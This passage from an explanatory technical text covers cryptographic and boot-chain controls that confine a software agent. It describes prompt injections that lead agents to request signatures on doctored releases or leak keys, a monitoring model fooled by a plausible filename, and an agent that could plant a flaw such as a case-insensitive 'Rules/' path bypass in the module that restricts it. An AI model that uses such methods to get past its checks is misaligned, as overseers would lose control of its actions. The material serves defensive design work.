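The matrix lets the operator add passwords to the key store but not read them back. Public-key encryption can enforce this, because the operator can encrypt a password for the core module without being able to decrypt the result. The matrix also lets the core module append to the log but not rewrite it. A signing key can't enforce that limit, because anyone who can sign the log can also sign a copy with an entry missing.

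Attribute-based encryption builds the access rule into the encrypted file. The company could encrypt a report under the policy "auditor, or developer on the security team" without listing the recipients, and a key would open it only if the key's attributes satisfied the policy. This method is much slower than ordinary public-key encryption, and it gets slower as the policy becomes more complex.

### The cost of taking a key back

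A program that checks a list can refuse someone as soon as the list changes, but a key goes on working. Garrison and colleagues measured what it takes to withdraw one. In their design, an organisation stores its files with a cloud provider that must not read them. Employees have roles, and each role carries permissions. Three kinds of record connect an employee to a file:

- the role's private keys, encrypted for each employee who has the role;
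- the file's symmetric key, encrypted for each role that may use the file;
- the file, encrypted with the symmetric key and signed with the key of whoever last changed it.

A reader decrypts these in order. Garrison and colleagues built one version with ordinary public-key encryption and another with identity-based encryption, where any text, such as the name of a role, can serve as a public key. The two had similar overhead.

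To remove one employee from a role, an administrator creates new keys for the role and encrypts them for each remaining member. She then re-encrypts the existing file keys for the new role key. Finally, she creates a new symmetric key for every file that the role can use and encrypts it for every role with access to that file. If the role has *u* users, and each file *f* has *v* versions of its key and *r* roles that may use it, the number of encryptions is roughly

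> *u* + Σ (*v* + *r*), summed over the role's files.

Suppose twenty of the company's agents share a role with access to 300 files. Each file has had one key so far, and two roles can access it. Removing one agent takes about 20 + 300 × (1 + 2) = 920 encryptions. Every file then has two key versions, so removing the next agent takes about 1,200.

To save work, the design leaves re-encrypting each file to the next person who changes it. Until then, a former member who kept the old symmetric key can still open the current version.

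Garrison and colleagues simulated the design on six real sets of roles, including sets from a university, a US veterans' healthcare list and a group of firewalls, with 35 to 493 users each. They simulated a hundred months for each set, with administrators making 0.6 to 2.2 changes a day, depending on the number of users. At most 30% of the changes removed a right. Removing one permission from a role took several encryptions on average. Removing one user from a role took hundreds or thousands, and in most sets also required new keys for tens or hundreds of files.

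They call such overhead "likely prohibitive", but their own timings are less alarming. Removing a user usually took more than 2 seconds of computation on a workstation of the time, and in some of the sets it often took more than 20 seconds. The estimates leave out communication, storage and coordination between simultaneous users. Even so, a company that removes an employee once a week could probably tolerate the overhead.

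Agents are a harder case because an agent that gains rights at the start of each job and loses them at the end may cause hundreds of removals a day. The company can avoid most of the resulting work by giving each job its own keys. If only job 17 uses a workspace key, the core module can erase the key when the job ends, and nobody else needs a new one.

Messaging Layer Security, an internet standard for encrypted group chat published in 2023, reduces part of this work by arranging the members' keys in a tree. The number of encryptions needed to remove a member then usually grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. In the example above, this would reduce the 20 but not the 900.

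Encryption also didn't remove the need for a reference monitor. Garrison and colleagues found that it does so only in systems that add users, files and permissions but never remove them, though some earlier papers had claimed or implied otherwise. In their design, the cloud provider checks the signature on each new version of a file before replacing the old one. Without that check, someone with no valid key could overwrite a file with nonsense. Readers would reject it, but the good version would be gone. The check has to use signatures rather than MACs, because a provider that could verify a MAC could also forge one.

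A storage system could instead accept every write as a new version and leave readers to find the latest one with a valid signature. This needs less trust in the provider, but former members might keep access to old versions through their old keys.

Garrison and colleagues also consider a simpler design, in which a trusted server inside the organisation holds all the keys, checks each request against an ordinary access list, and needs only symmetric encryption. The software agent's core module already works much like this server, so for a company with one such agent, elaborate cryptography between the core module and the model's process would add little. The keys matter more for data on disks, in backups and on other companies' servers, where the core module cannot check every access.

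### What the model has already read

A language model normally needs data in plain text to work on it. For the agent to repair a function, the core module has to decrypt the source code and pass it to the model. Encryption can therefore control whether the model gets a file, but not what it does with the contents.

In *Security of AI Agents*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to get round this by giving models encrypted fields. In one test, the model had to cut a piece out of an encrypted string, and a program outside the model decrypted the answer. Over 100 tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 49% of the time with encrypted text and 47% with plain text, while GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 55% and 57% of the time. Encryption made little difference to the success rate, but it was very weak. The method requires that encrypting a slice of the text give the same result as slicing the encrypted text. For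 a one-character slice, this means a letter must have the same substitute wherever it appears. Any cipher that meets the requirement is therefore a simple substitution, which people can break in ordinary prose by counting letters.

He and colleagues also tried fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. They gave the model a list of encrypted numbers, tools for adding and multiplying them, and tasks such as finding the sum of two entries. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in 85% of tasks, compared with 99% when the numbers were unencrypted, and GPT-4 Turbo in 89%, compared with 94%. The model could do these tasks without knowing the values because it only had to choose the right entries and the right tool. Like the dual-LLM pattern, this approach only suits jobs whose steps don't depend on what the data contains.

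In principle, the whole model could also run under homomorphic encryption, because a language model's computation is largely additions and multiplications. But this is very slow, and most demonstrations published up to 2025 used models far smaller than those in commercial agents. In 2026 the method is better suited to narrow calculations, such as totalling a column of encrypted salaries, than to running a coding agent.

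Faster hardware would make homomorphic encryption more practical for protecting privacy, but it would not help control what the model does. The encryption hides data from whoever runs the machine, but the data still affects the model's output in the same way. A malicious instruction in an encrypted bug report would steer the model as effectively as one in plain text. Someone would also have to decrypt the output before the core module could act on it.

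Revocation is also weaker because the model needs plain text. Erasing a key stops the model from opening a file again, but by then the contents may be in its current input, its notes, a draft in the workspace or an email to a customer. The operator can end the session, delete any notes recorded as coming from that file, and discard the workspace, but can't recall the email.

Training on the agent's transcripts would cause a more lasting problem. He et al. warn that a model fine-tuned on users' conversations may memorise private details, such as account numbers, and reveal them to other people. Changing the encryption keys would not remove those details from the weights. Operators should therefore assume that letting a model read something is hard to reverse, and grant read access for one job at a time.

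### Keys that the agent uses but never sees

The model has to read source code to do its work, but not passwords or signing keys. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes three ways companies now supply these secrets to agents' tools. The simplest is to leave the key in a settings file or an environment variable, where any tool the agent runs can read it. The second is to keep the key in a software vault, which places it in the tool server's memory when a tool needs it. The third also isolates that server from the rest of the machine. In all three, the key is at some point in memory that software can read. In early 2026, an attacker obtained private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in under five minutes by putting instructions in an email.

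A broker such as Nono's, which replaces a stand-in with the real password outside the sandbox, keeps the key away from the agent. The broker still has the key in memory, so an attacker who takes over the broker can copy it. A hardware keystore, such as a hardware security module, a smart card or the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) found in many computers, removes that exposure. The device generates a private key internally and has no command for releasing it. A program sends data to the device and gets back a signature. Some devices can also restrict a key to approved software.

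Sambrook and Sovio, who work on hardware security at Huawei, connected a keystore to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. They tested mostly on a software emulator and confirmed that the same code worked with a physical TPM. With the key in hardware, an injected instruction to print the key file fails because no such file exists. This holds no matter how capable or easily tricked the model is, provided the device itself is secure.

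However, an attacker may not need the key to get the company's signature on a doctored release, because they can persuade the agent to request it. The keystore then receives a properly formed request through a valid session and returns a genuine signature.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory so it could keep usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for debugging output. One user chose the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Each program had followed its rules, but the compiler had used a permission meant for its own purposes on a file the user had named.

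The software agent and the keystore can act as two such deputies in a row. The writer of a bug report has no right to the company's signature, but the report can lead the agent to request one from the keystore, which can use a key the agent can't access. The request to the keystore doesn't show that the idea came from the bug report.

Hardy proposed using capabilities, so that a user would have to hand the compiler a capability for the output file along with the request. This user had none for the billing file. Capabilities help the software agent in the same way if each one is specific enough. A capability to "sign with the release key" is too broad, because signing the doctored release requires the same right as signing the real one.

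Narrowing an agent's permissions is the easiest improvement. In Sambrook and Sovio's system, a program outside the agent takes under a millisecond to reject any tool or type of argument that isn't on the operator's allowlist. An agent allowed only to sign documents can't delete keys, for example, though it could still sign the wrong document.

Short expiry limits how long an attacker can exploit a session. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, sessions lasted five minutes and allowed fifteen signatures. They tried four attacks twenty times each: reusing an old login, altering a session token, replacing the user's recorded request and exceeding the quota. All eighty attempts failed. But an injected instruction usually takes effect during a legitimate session, and one signature is enough for a false release, so expiry and quotas reduce the number of bad signatures but don't prevent the first.

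### Approval of the exact request

Approval can prevent the first bad signature if it covers the exact data to be signed. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator computes the hash of the document that needs a signature and registers that hash with the checking program. If the agent later asks for a signature on anything else, the hashes differ and the program refuses. The agent has no tool for changing the registered hash.

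Sambrook and Sovio tested this with attacks based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of instructions hidden in data that agents read. They combined three user tasks with four attacks meant to make the agent sign a substitute document or reveal a key, and ran each combination four times on each of three models, for 144 trials. The attacks succeeded in 18.1% of trials without the checks and in none with them. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with the checks extends up to 2.6%.

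The zero mostly confirms that the program works as designed, since a hash comparison rejects a different document whatever the model does. The unprotected figure is more useful because it shows the danger of relying on hardware alone. In the substitution attacks, 22.2% of attempts produced a signature even though the key was already in the keystore. The 18.1% average shouldn't be read as typical of language models because it leaves out a fourth model, against which only one of 48 attacks succeeded.

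The checks did not block any legitimate task that a model attempted, but each of those tasks either had a registered hash or received automatic approval from the test program.

Often the operator can't register a hash in advance. Sambrook and Sovio give the example of a coding agent that has to find and fix a bug, where the fix doesn't exist until the agent has read the code. In such cases, their system has a second language model compare the request with the user's original instruction, then prompts a person to approve the signature. They tested these fallbacks by hiding instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools. The table combines results for two models, except in the last row, which covers one.

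| What the operator had fixed | Check in force | Successful attacks without the check | Successful attacks with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document's exact contents | Comparison of hashes | 17 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Nothing | A person's approval | 56 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| The document's name; the substitute had an unrelated name | Second language model only | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| The document's name; the substitute had a similar name | Second language model only | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
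| Nothing | Second language model only | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The second language model is a poor security check. When the user asked for a signature on `contract.txt`, it blocked every attempt to substitute `appendix_b.txt`, but it blocked none in 60 trials when the attacker named the substitute `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`. The model was given the file's name and size but not its contents, so a plausible name was enough to get past it. Sambrook and Sovio report this failure prominently and don't rely on the model for any of their guarantees. They keep it because it can reject clumsy attacks before a person has to look at them.

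The result for human approval needs more caution than the table suggests. In the attack trials, nobody answered the approval request, and the system treated silence as refusal. In the trials of legitimate work, the test program approved requests automatically. The experiment therefore shows that the system withholds a signature until the request is approved, but not that a person can tell a good request from a bad one. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge NVIDIA's warning that people get into the habit of clicking yes, and their prototype doesn't limit the number of requests.

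The prototype also depends on every request going through the checking program, which is Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor. Git can use the same hardware keystore directly to sign a new version of the source code. If the agent can open a command shell on a machine set up this way, it can run Git and get a signature without any checks. Sambrook and Sovio therefore tell companies to use separate keys for people and agents, and to keep the direct connection off any machine an agent can reach.

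The checks are fast enough for occasional signatures, such as those on software releases, but too slow for a service that signs every message it sends. A signature took about 10 milliseconds with the emulator and 350 with the TPM, and the second language model added roughly a second. That model could handle fewer than one request a second, regardless of how many agents were waiting.

### Approving a sequence of actions

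A single hash covers a single document. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, extend the idea to a series of actions that a person approves with one signature. Each step has a template that names a tool and says which arguments it may receive. For a release, the templates might be *T*₁, run the tests on version X; *T*₂, build version X; and *T*₃, upload the result to the company's server. Leaving out an introductory block in the original scheme, a program on the developer's machine links them from the last to the first:

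> *B*₃ = *T*₃ followed by zeros
> *B*₂ = *T*₂ followed by *H*(*B*₃)
> *B*₁ = *T*₁ followed by *H*(*B*₂)

Here *H* is a hash function. The developer signs *H*(*B*₁) together with the number of steps. When the work begins, a checking program verifies the signature and confirms that *B*₁ has the signed hash. The program then permits only an action that fits *T*₁. Next, it uses the hash inside *B*₁ to check *B*₂, and so on. An attacker who changes, removes or reorders a step would have to forge the signature or find different data with the same hash. Weng and colleagues prove that, if neither is feasible, a hijacked model has only a negligible chance of carrying out an action that fits none of the approved templates.

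In their AgentDojo tests, attacks led DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5-Chat to make unauthorised tool calls in 69.4% of runs without the scheme and in none with it. GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 44.4% to 8.3%. The remaining cases came from an attack that counts as successful if the model only mentions a certain hotel, which the scheme doesn't try to prevent. They also tested attacks that change only an argument in a tool call, such as the payee of a bill. All 85 of these succeeded against GPT-4o mini without the scheme, and none did with it.

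The strictness reduced the agent's performance when no attacker was present. On 30 office tasks from another benchmark, TheAgentCompany, the agent completed five without the scheme and four with it, and its average score for partly completed tasks fell from 32.8% to 26.9%. Under attack, it completed four tasks with the scheme and one without it.

The proof covers only actions outside the templates. If a template lets the agent email any customer, an attacker may be able to choose which one. A tighter template leaves less room for abuse, but whoever writes it has to know more about the job beforehand. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents, such as coding assistants, for this reason.

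The software agent can still use the method for the predictable part of its work. It reads, experiments and writes drafts in its workspace without access to the release key. A finished draft then goes through the release procedure described earlier. The developer's approval covers the hash of the copy she reviewed and the steps for releasing it. The keystore signs only if the hash matches, so the agent can't substitute another version after the review. For an important release, the company could require signatures from several people.

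The developer should still read the differences themselves, since the hash can't protect her from a misleading summary.

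## How does a signed core module stay unchanged?

The core module carries out most of the checks described so far, so an attacker who replaces it with an altered copy removes all of them. The module can't prevent this by checking its own code, because an altered copy could skip that check. Another component has to check the module before it runs, and something has to check that component too. The chain ends at a root of trust, a key or chip that the machine trusts without checking.

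### From source code to a running module

For the software agent, the chain might have six steps:

1. A build machine that the agent can't reach compiles the source code into the file that will run.
2. The build machine computes the file's 32-byte digest.
3. An employee carries the digest to a computer with no network connection, which holds the private key, and brings back a signature.
4. When the agent's machine starts, code fixed permanently in its processor checks the signature on the boot loader, the small program that starts the operating system. The boot loader checks the kernel, and the kernel checks the core module.
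5. If the signature and the digest match, the machine runs the module.
6. If either fails to match, the machine stops.

Android phones work in much this way. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*, a phone copies each small partition into memory, hashes the copy and refuses to load Android if the result differs from the expected hash. The copy has to come first, because if a machine hashed the file on disk and then read it again to run it, an attacker who controlled the disk could supply the good version for hashing and an altered one for running.

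Companies are often tempted to automate the third step. On March 31, 2026, a workflow that OpenAI used to sign its macOS apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. OpenAI's *Axios developer tool compromise* says the workflow had access to the signing certificate. According to *OpenAI Revokes macOS Certificate After Axios Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the company treated the certificate as potentially exposed and revoked it as a precaution, but theft was not proven. If the key had been offline, the malicious library might still have tampered with an app before anyone signed it, but it could not have copied the key. The Update Framework, an open-source design for secure software updates, forbids automated online keys in any role that the receiving machines ultimately trust.

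### Refusing and recording

The six steps describe verified boot, which refuses to run a component that fails its check. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* treats the check as a Clark–Wilson procedure because the check turns an untrusted component into a trusted one. According to slides from Masaryk University (2020), the check relies on the owner of the private key to sign only valid programs.

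Measured boot refuses nothing. Before each component runs, the previous one computes its digest and sends it to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip mentioned above. The TPM keeps a register that programs can't set directly. They can only "extend" it, which replaces the old value *R* with

> *R*′ = *H*(*R* followed by the digest)

The register starts at zero. If the boot loader, kernel and core module have digests *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, its final value is *H*(*H*(*H*(0, *d*₁), *d*₂), *d*₃). Altering the core module changes *d*₃ and therefore the final value. Once it is running, the altered module can extend the register again, but it cannot practically find an input that restores the expected value.

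The component that takes the first measurement is not itself measured, so it has to be trusted. In most configurations, the open-source firmware coreboot stores the earliest digests in a log and passes them to the TPM only after setting it up, according to its *Measured Boot* documentation. Any code that can edit the log in the meantime also belongs to the trusted computing base.

Recording that a module was altered helps only if something acts on the record. With attestation, the TPM signs the register's value and the machine sends it to the operator's server, which can cut off the machine if the value is wrong. Sealing, which TU Dresden's *Trusted Computing* defines as binding information to a measured configuration, needs no server. The operator could seal the agent's run key, from which the core module computes the memory and workspace keys, to the expected register value. An altered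 module would still start, but the TPM would withhold the run key, so the module could not decrypt the agent's memory or workspace. Lanzaboote's *Measured Boot*, the documentation of a Linux start-up tool, describes the same arrangement for a computer's disk encryption key, with the option of also requiring a PIN.

Sealing to one exact value is awkward because correcting a single character in the core module changes *d*₃, and the TPM then withholds the key even from an approved version. *Brave New Trusted Boot World* proposes that Linux stop relying on such "brittle" hashes, which engineers must update for every sealed secret whenever the operating system changes. The operator can instead seal the key to a public key, so that the TPM accepts any register value the operator has signed. This makes updates easy, but the signature for an old module with a known flaw remains valid, so that module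 can still obtain the key.

The Linux proposal also ties secrets to particular phases of start-up. The software agent's core module could fetch the run key while loading, then extend the register again before the first job. The register would then no longer have the value that releases the key, so a command that the model requests couldn't get the key from the TPM. The key would still be in the core module's memory, where sealing doesn't protect it.

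An operator can combine verified boot with sealing. Verified boot prevents an altered module from starting on the agent's machine. If a thief moves the disk to a computer without verified boot, only the original chip can release the sealed key, unless someone breaks the chip.

### Checking a partition as the machine reads it

If the core module and its operating system occupy an 8 GiB partition, hashing all of it at every start would be slow and would miss any change made to the disk after startup. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes a tool that checks each block of a read-only partition when the machine reads it. Android uses dm-verity for its larger partitions.

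The tool uses a hash tree. The 8 GiB partition is divided into 4 KiB blocks, which gives 2³³ / 2¹² = 2,097,152 blocks. Each block has a 32-byte hash, and 128 of these hashes fit in one 4 KiB block. The tool then hashes the blocks of hashes, and repeats this until a single block remains.

| Level of the tree | Number of hashes | Blocks to store them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2,097,152 | 16,384 | 64 MiB |
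| Middle | 16,384 | 128 | 512 KiB |
| Top | 128 | 1 | 4 KiB |

The hash of the top block is the root hash. It is only 32 bytes long but depends on every byte of the partition. The three levels take up about 64.5 MiB, or 0.8% of the partition's size. Three levels can cover at most 128³ = 2,097,152 data blocks, which is exactly how many the partition has, so one more would require a fourth level.

Suppose an attacker changes a byte in data block 1,000,000, counting from zero. That block's hash is stored in block 7,812 of the lowest level. The hash of block 7,812 is in block 61 of the middle level, whose own hash is in the top block. When the machine reads the altered data block, it computes a hash that doesn't match the stored one. The attacker can replace the stored hash, but this changes block 7,812 and causes a mismatch one level up. If he corrects every level, he ends with a different root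 hash, which he can't substitute for the original because the operator signed the original. To check one data block, the machine hashes at most four blocks of 4 KiB each, and fewer if it has already checked some of the tree.

Any legitimate write would also change the root hash and require a new signature. Signing again after every write is acceptable for a core module that changes once a month but unworkable for a workspace that changes every second.

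By default, a read fails if the hashes don't match. The Linux tool can instead be set to restart the machine, halt it, or, with `ignore_corruption`, log the damage and deliver the altered data anyway. Another setting, `check_at_most_once`, saves time by checking each data block only on its first read. This can miss changes made while the machine is running, though it catches those made while the machine was off.

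When Android finds damage while the phone is running, it restarts the phone, warns the user, and afterwards returns an error to any program that tries to read the damaged block. This fairly lenient response gives people a chance to rescue their photographs. An operator would probably want the software agent's machine to halt instead, because a core module with an unreadable block might keep running without one of its checks.

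### Updating the rules from version 7 to version 8

The rules file changes more often than the core module, and a bad change to it can be just as harmful. Suppose the company requires signatures from three of five named employees. The signed core module contains all five employees' public keys and the required number of signatures. Version 7 of the rules is in force, and the operator wants version 8 to let the agent edit the company's documentation.

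A developer drafts the file and writes the version number, 8, inside the part the employees will sign, so that an attacker can't relabel an old file as version 9. Each employee who signs compares the draft with version 7, hashes it on her own device and signs the digest with her own key. One employee is on holiday and another hasn't replied, but three signatures are enough.

The core module then checks that the new file's version number is higher than the current one and that three different keys made valid signatures. If it only counted signatures, one person could sign three times. It saves the file first and then raises a protected counter from 7 to 8, in case the power fails between the two steps. A machine with version 8 on disk and 7 in the counter can still start and raise the counter later. With version 7 on disk and 8 in the counter, it would reject its only rules file.

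An attacker now needs three keys, while the company can lose two and still issue updates. If each key had a 5% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least three would be

> 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

This protection depends heavily on the employees signing independently. On October 29, 2026, an online marketplace for code editor extensions carried a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the tampered version let the attacker log in to developers' machines and affected at most 5,000 users of the Cursor editor. Five employees who all use the same editor, and keep their signing keys on the laptops where they run it, could lose all five keys in one such incident. Keeping the keys on separate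 hardware devices would help, though malware on a laptop might still show each employee one draft and send another to the device for signing.

The Update Framework's *TUF client spec*, an early draft, defines a file as valid if and only if it has enough signatures. If three people sign without reading the file, requiring three signatures gives no more protection than one careless signer.

### Replaying version 6

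Version 6 of the rules let the agent release small fixes without approval, but the company removed that permission in version 7. Version 6 and its three signatures still exist in old backups. An attacker who can write to the disk that holds the rules file copies version 6 over version 8 and waits for the machine to restart.

Without a counter, the core module loads version 6 because the file is correctly formed and has valid signatures from three different employees. The agent can then release software without approval again. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything, because a signature remains mathematically valid forever and version 6 couldn't have included a record of its later replacement.

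With the counter, the module also compares version numbers. The Android Open Source Project's verified-boot software rejects a file if its number is lower than the stored one. Under this rule, the machine refuses the file because 6 is less than 8. The counter needs better protection than the file does. If it were stored on the same disk, the attacker could reset it to 6 by restoring the entire disk from an old backup. A TPM can hold a counter that programs can increase but not decrease. Android requires tamper-evident storage, which the Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity* defines as storage where the boot loader can detect changes made from inside Android.

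The core module is vulnerable to an attack that *Use Verified Boot* describes for Android phones. An attacker who finds a flaw that gives him control of a phone only until the next restart can use that time to install an older, correctly signed version of Android with a worse flaw. He then restarts the phone and uses the second flaw to gain permanent control.

Counters can prevent an operator from deliberately returning to an earlier version. If version 2.4 of the core module crashes, version 2.3 may be the quickest remedy. Nordic Semiconductor's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* therefore separates the security counter from the version number and raises the counter only when a release fixes a security flaw. But according to Copperhead's *verified boot*, device makers are reluctant to raise it, partly because they want to test old releases, and the protection goes unused. For the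 rules file, the company can avoid this problem by raising the counter with every version. To undo version 8, it signs the text of version 7 as version 9.

The comparison itself can also be wrong. Vulners' *GHSA 66X3 6CW3 V5GJ*, a security notice, describes a flaw in go-tuf, an implementation of The Update Framework. go-tuf did not check for rollback correctly in some of its files, so an attacker could make machines install older software than they already had on record.

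The Update Framework's *Security* lists several related attacks that a counter doesn't stop. An attacker who controls the network can withhold version 8, leaving the machine on version 7 with no sign that anything newer exists. The framework's remedy is to have trust expire unless someone renews it. If version 7 is valid for thirty days, the agent stops when that period ends, provided the machine's clock is right. An attacker might also combine new rules with an old core module that can't interpret them. The operator can prevent this by signing one list that contains the digests of both.

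### What a start-up check misses

Verified boot can work correctly and still start a core module that an attacker can control, because the module may have contained a flaw when the operator signed it. Suppose that a very long file name makes the module overwrite part of its own memory. The module's signature is valid, and the agent can trigger the flaw by creating a file with such a name. Restarting the machine removes whatever the attacker did in memory but leaves the flaw, which he can use again. Only a software update fixes the flaw, and the counter then prevents the machine from going back to the flawed version.

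A module can be changed in memory even if its file on disk stays the same. A hash tree checks data as it is read from disk, but nothing in the start-up chain rechecks the running copy, and an agent's machine may run for months between restarts. The operator can limit how long a change in memory lasts by restarting the machine every night. The kernel can also mark the module's code as read-only while it runs, but this protection depends on the kernel having no exploitable flaw.

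Unsigned settings can defeat a check on signed code. The Linux hash-tree tool receives its root hash and options when it is set up, sometimes through the kernel's command line, which is a short text passed to the kernel by the boot loader. According to the documentation, the command line must be part of the verified chain. If it isn't, an attacker can add `ignore_corruption` or supply the root hash of their own partition. The software agent has similar settings, such as an environment variable that gives the core module the path to the rules file.

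A thief with the signing key doesn't need any of these openings. In 2023 an extortion group called Money Message claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data from the computer and motherboard maker MSI, and demanded $4 million. Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report* says the group later began to publish the data. The data included private keys for signing the firmware of 57 products, and keys for Intel Boot Guard, which a processor uses to check the first firmware it runs. Press reports at the time counted 116 products with leaked Boot Guard keys, while a later summary by Binarly (2023), the firm that found them, gives 166.

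Firmware signed with one of these keys passes the check on the machines that trust it. A rollback counter doesn't help, since the thief can put any version number in a file he signs. Intel told ServeTheHome that computer manufacturers generate the keys and that they are not Intel's own signing keys (*Intel Boot Guard OEM private key allegedly leaked*, 2023). The hash of the manufacturer's key is fixed in the hardware, which matters more to the owner of an affected machine than who generated the key. Duo's *Intel BootGuard firmware signing keys found in MSI data leak* quotes Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, calling such keys "very hard to revoke or change".

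If a company fixes its root-of-trust key in hardware so that an attacker can't replace it, the company can't replace it either. A sensible compromise is to use the permanent key only for signing a list of working keys. The permanent key can then stay in a safe, and the company can replace a stolen working key by issuing a new list instead of replacing hardware, which is expensive. In October 2026 Keystone, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, announced that a website breach had exposed the key used to verify that its devices are genuine. According to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026), counterfeits could pass the check.

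A company that trusts other organisations' certificates can be harmed by a security failure elsewhere, even if its own keys are safe. In April 2026 an attacker sent support staff at DigiCert, which issues code-signing certificates, a malicious file disguised as a customer's screenshot, and gained access to codes for certificates that customers had ordered but not yet collected. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of them tied to the attacker, and that some had been used to sign malware. No customer had lost an existing key. The software agent's machine should therefore accept the operator's own public keys for the core module, rather than every certificate that a well-known authority has issued.

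### Who wrote the module, and with what tools?

A signature covers the file a build produces but doesn't verify the tools that made it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how serious this gap can be. He described an attack through the compiler, the program that turns source code into a program a computer can run.

The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. Thompson first showed how a compiler can keep information that is missing from its source. To make the compiler read `\v` as character number 11, a programmer writes the number 11 in the source once and compiles it. After that, the source can define `\v` as `\v`, because the existing compiler puts the number into the new one.

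Thompson then used the same trick to change the compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After compiling this once, he could delete both changes from the source. Every later compiler would still contain them, and every login program would accept his password, with no trace in any source code. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects against untrusted code.

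Thompson has confirmed that he carried out the attack internally, according to the notes in *Trusting Trust*. A mistake in his version made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Somebody in another department noticed, and accidentally removed the trap while rebuilding the compiler from assembly code. Viruses have also spread through compilers, including one that affected the Delphi programming language in 2009 (jpluimers, 2016, *Ken Thompson*).

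A trap in the compiler could remove a check from the software agent's core module even if the operator reviews clean source, signs the compiled module offline and verifies the signature at every start. Thompson worried about the people who supply the tools. AI developers have another reason to ask who wrote their code, because models now generate much of it.

Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Both figures come from companies that sell coding models. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código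 de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic's filing doesn't define a "contribution" and warns that third parties have not verified several of its metrics. Neither figure shows how much of the code that confines the models is AI-written. But when AI writes this much of a company's code, the company would need a deliberate policy to keep a model from drafting the module that will later restrict it.

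An agent that drafted the module has an advantage over an ordinary attacker, because it has already seen the source code that the access matrix hides from it and might have left a flaw there, by mistake or on purpose. For example, the module might refuse every write to a path beginning with `rules/`, while the file system ignores case. A write to `Rules/limits` would then pass the check and change the rules. This is a common programming error, so a reviewer would find it hard to tell whether the agent had intended it.

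The obvious safeguard is human review. AI-written source is easier to check than Thompson's compiler in one respect, because the flaw is visible in the source. Google says human developers review its AI-generated code, and Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing it line by line. But Anthropic also reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If reviewing a colleague's work took half an hour a day in 2024, reviewing it with the same care would now take over 22 hours a day. Anthropic also uses Claude to review code, which saves time, but the reviewer may miss the same flaws as the author.

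No company can read everything at that rate, but it doesn't have to. A core module of a few thousand lines is short enough for several people to read closely. This is a practical reason for Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small. The operator has to keep the module small, since a model that adds code quickly can make it large within weeks.

**Reproducible builds** help detect tampering between the source and the finished file. Engineers remove everything that varies from one build to another, such as the date and the order in which the compiler reads files, so that the same source always produces the same bytes. Several people then build the module on separate machines and compare digests before anyone signs. If an attacker alters the module on one machine, its digest will differ from the others. The comparison won't reveal the `Rules/` flaw, because every machine reproduces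 it, or Thompson's trap, if every machine uses the same infected compiler.

**Independent compilation** is a reply to Thompson himself. David A. Wheeler developed the method, called diverse double-compiling, in his doctoral dissertation of 2009. Let *A* be the suspect compiler and *s* its source code, and let *T* be a second compiler from an unrelated supplier. The test has three steps:

1. Compile *s* with *T*. The result, *A*₁, contains different bytes from *A* because *T* translates code in its own way, but it should behave as *s* specifies.
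2. Compile *s* again, this time with *A*₁, to get *A*₂.
3. Compare *A*₂ with *A*, byte for byte.

The two files should be identical if *A* doesn't contain Thompson's trap and came from compiling *s* with itself, since compilers that behave the same way produce the same output. If *A* contains the trap, the files will differ, because *T* didn't insert it into *A*₁. The method requires a compiler whose output doesn't vary between runs. *T* may have faults, as long as it doesn't contain a trap that affects this test. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read that code.

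All three replies assume some independence between the people or tools involved. A company could lose that independence without noticing if it let one model draft the core module, review the draft, maintain the build scripts and update both compilers. It can keep more of that independence by having people write the module by hand and by keeping the agent away from the build tools. People also make mistakes like the one with `Rules/`, but then the system the module confines would have no part in choosing them.

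## What does a signature on model weights prove?

A signature on a file of model weights can show who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. People can read a core module of a few thousand lines before they sign it, but they can't check the weights this way. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each fills 140 GB, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the model will do.

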